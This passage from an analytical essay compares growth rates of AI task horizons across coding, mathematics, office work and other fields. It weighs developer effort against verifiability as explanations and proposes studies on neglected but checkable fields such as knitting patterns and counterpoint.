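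METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration. If that's right, a focus on coding could indirectly speed up AI progress in every other field, because better coding agents help researchers build better models of all kinds. Growth rates could then be similar across fields even if developers had mainly targeted coding. But this effect can hardly explain the speed-up of 2024, because the best agents at the time struggled with tasks longer than an hour.

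### Does open-ended work lag behind?

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is less well defined. This is consistent with METR's judgement tasks, on which models did worse than people.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They argue that most attempts to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research use verifiable tasks, and so miss the problem. In their own project, CRUX, agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

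The rejections are good evidence of a gap, but they don't show that it is growing. Showing that would require measuring open-ended work at two dates, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models. METR compared models a year apart and rated the newer models' evaluation designs higher. Coding also improved a great deal in that year, so the gap may well have widened, but nobody can measure both improvements on the same scale.

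On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, the log-odds of success rose at least about as fast as on METR's software tasks, even though people judge the work and there are no hidden tests to pass. We would expect the opposite if progress happened only where a program can check the answer. However, the early data are limited, so this is only weak evidence.

### The predictions against the measured rates

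The rates in the table are monthly rises in the log-odds of success, except where it gives doubling times.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effort goes to coding | Other fields grow more slowly than software (0.15–0.17) | Wrong for mathematics (0.4–0.47), computer use (0.17) and freelance projects (0.23); right for office text (0.04) |
| Reinforcement learning favours verifiable tasks | Mathematics keeps pace and judgement lags | Right for mathematics; judgement is below expert level, at an unknown rate; freelance projects do not fit |
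| General ability | Rates agree and scores rise together | Scores do rise together; rates agree for software, security (4.7 months against 4.2) and computer use, but not for mathematics or office text |
| The datasets mislead | Doubling times change with the human times | Right for SWE-bench Verified (70 days becomes about 170); does not explain the lead in mathematics |

Task horizons have grown faster in mathematics than in software, and about as fast in several other fields, so developers' focus on coding does not by itself explain the fast growth in software. Developers probably also concentrate on mathematics and a growing number of other areas, but this broader explanation is much harder to test.

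A purely general trend does not fit the evidence either. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor far more in mathematics than in coding, and between August and November 2025 OpenAI's models improved sharply in security while their horizon on METR's tasks barely changed. Targeted work on individual fields could produce such uneven gains, but a single ability that determined performance in every field would not.

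The slow rise on office text is less convincing than it looks. Although log-odds don't depend on the human times, they depend on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model improves by 2 log-odds on every task in a test. If the tasks are equally hard and it starts at 50%, its score rises to 88%. If half the tasks are very easy (98% success at the start) and half very hard (2%), the same improvement raises its score only from 50% to 56.4%, or by 0.26 log-odds.

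The office tasks ranged from a minute to a week and were judged by many different people, which probably explains some of their slow growth. FrontierMath's hardest tier contains only research-level problems, which may differ less in difficulty and so make growth in mathematics look faster. But this bias would have to be large to explain all of the threefold difference from software, and Project Euler, where the fitted curve allows for differences in difficulty, also suggests faster growth than in software.

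### Why effort and verifiability are hard to separate

Developers choose what to train on, and they choose verifiable tasks partly because training on them works. Almost every field with a measured growth rate is therefore either both verifiable and popular with developers or neither. A simple model makes the problem clear:

monthly rise in log-odds = g + e × E + v × V

Here E is 1 if developers train hard for the field and 0 if they don't, and V is 1 if a program can check the work and 0 if it can't. The constant g is the growth common to every field, e is the extra growth from effort, and v is the extra growth from verifiability.

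Software has E = 1 and V = 1, and its task horizon grows at about 0.16. If we set both to 0 for office text, g is 0.04 and e + v is 0.12. The data fit equally well whether effort accounts for all of the 0.12, verifiability does, or each accounts for half. More coding and mathematics benchmarks would not separate the two effects, because they would all have E = 1 and V = 1.

To separate the two, we need fields where only one of them is present:

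| | Developers train for it | Developers neglect it |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check it | coding, mathematics | WeirdML comes closest |
| People have to judge it | everyday writing and conversation | scoring philosophical arguments |

Time horizons on WeirdML grew steadily through 2024 and 2025 and did not speed up with those on the other datasets, even though its tasks are easy to check. This fits the view that developers' effort matters. But WeirdML still tests coding, and its limit of five attempts may have held reasoning models back.

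Counting objects in a picture is another candidate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it, along with reasoning about physical space, among the simple tasks that leading systems still struggled with. Answers are very easy to check, because a program can draw a million pictures with known numbers of objects. Developers may not have thought the task worth the trouble. Alternatively, the way models process images may make counting difficult however much they are trained, in which case neither effort nor verifiability explains the failure.

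### Testing a field that developers neglected

A better test would use several fields where work is easy to check but companies have little reason to train their models. Knitting patterns might be suitable, since a program can work out whether a pattern gives the right shape. Exercises in strict counterpoint, a style of musical composition, might also be suitable because its rules are precise enough for a program to apply. Researchers could run models released since 2024 on the same private tasks, with the same tools and token limits, and compare the growth in task horizons with growth on coding tasks of similar difficulty.

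If the neglected fields grew at about 0.16 a month, developers' effort on a particular field could not be what matters. Models might have learned to test their own work from other checkable tasks, which would help in any field where work can be checked. If growth were only 0.04, verifiability would have no effect by itself, but it could still matter a great deal when combined with effort, because reinforcement learning needs both a developer who wants to train for the task and a way to score the attempts. To test this, researchers would also have to follow a field that developers train for but cannot check automatically.

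The study need not be very expensive, because comparing log-odds does not require measuring how long tasks take humans, which is the costly part of estimating a horizon. Over a year, the two growth rates would raise the log-odds by about 1.9 and 0.5. With 100 tasks in a field and a starting success rate near 50%, the sampling error on the gain would be around 0.6 or 0.7 in either direction, which should usually be small enough to tell the two rates apart.

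Choosing the fields would be harder. Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which fields are unusual. Even knitting may not be, since the internet has plenty of knitting patterns. Researchers also tend to notice tests on which the best models do badly, and a study that chose its fields for that reason would be almost certain to find slow progress at the start. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose the fields before running any model.

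A developer could test this more directly by training two copies of a model with the same total compute, one with the usual share of coding tasks and the other with most of them replaced by other work, and then testing both on all kinds of tasks. If the second copy fell behind only at coding, the developer's choice of training tasks would explain much of the growth in software horizons. If it also fell behind at mathematics and computer use, coding practice would be helping models in general.
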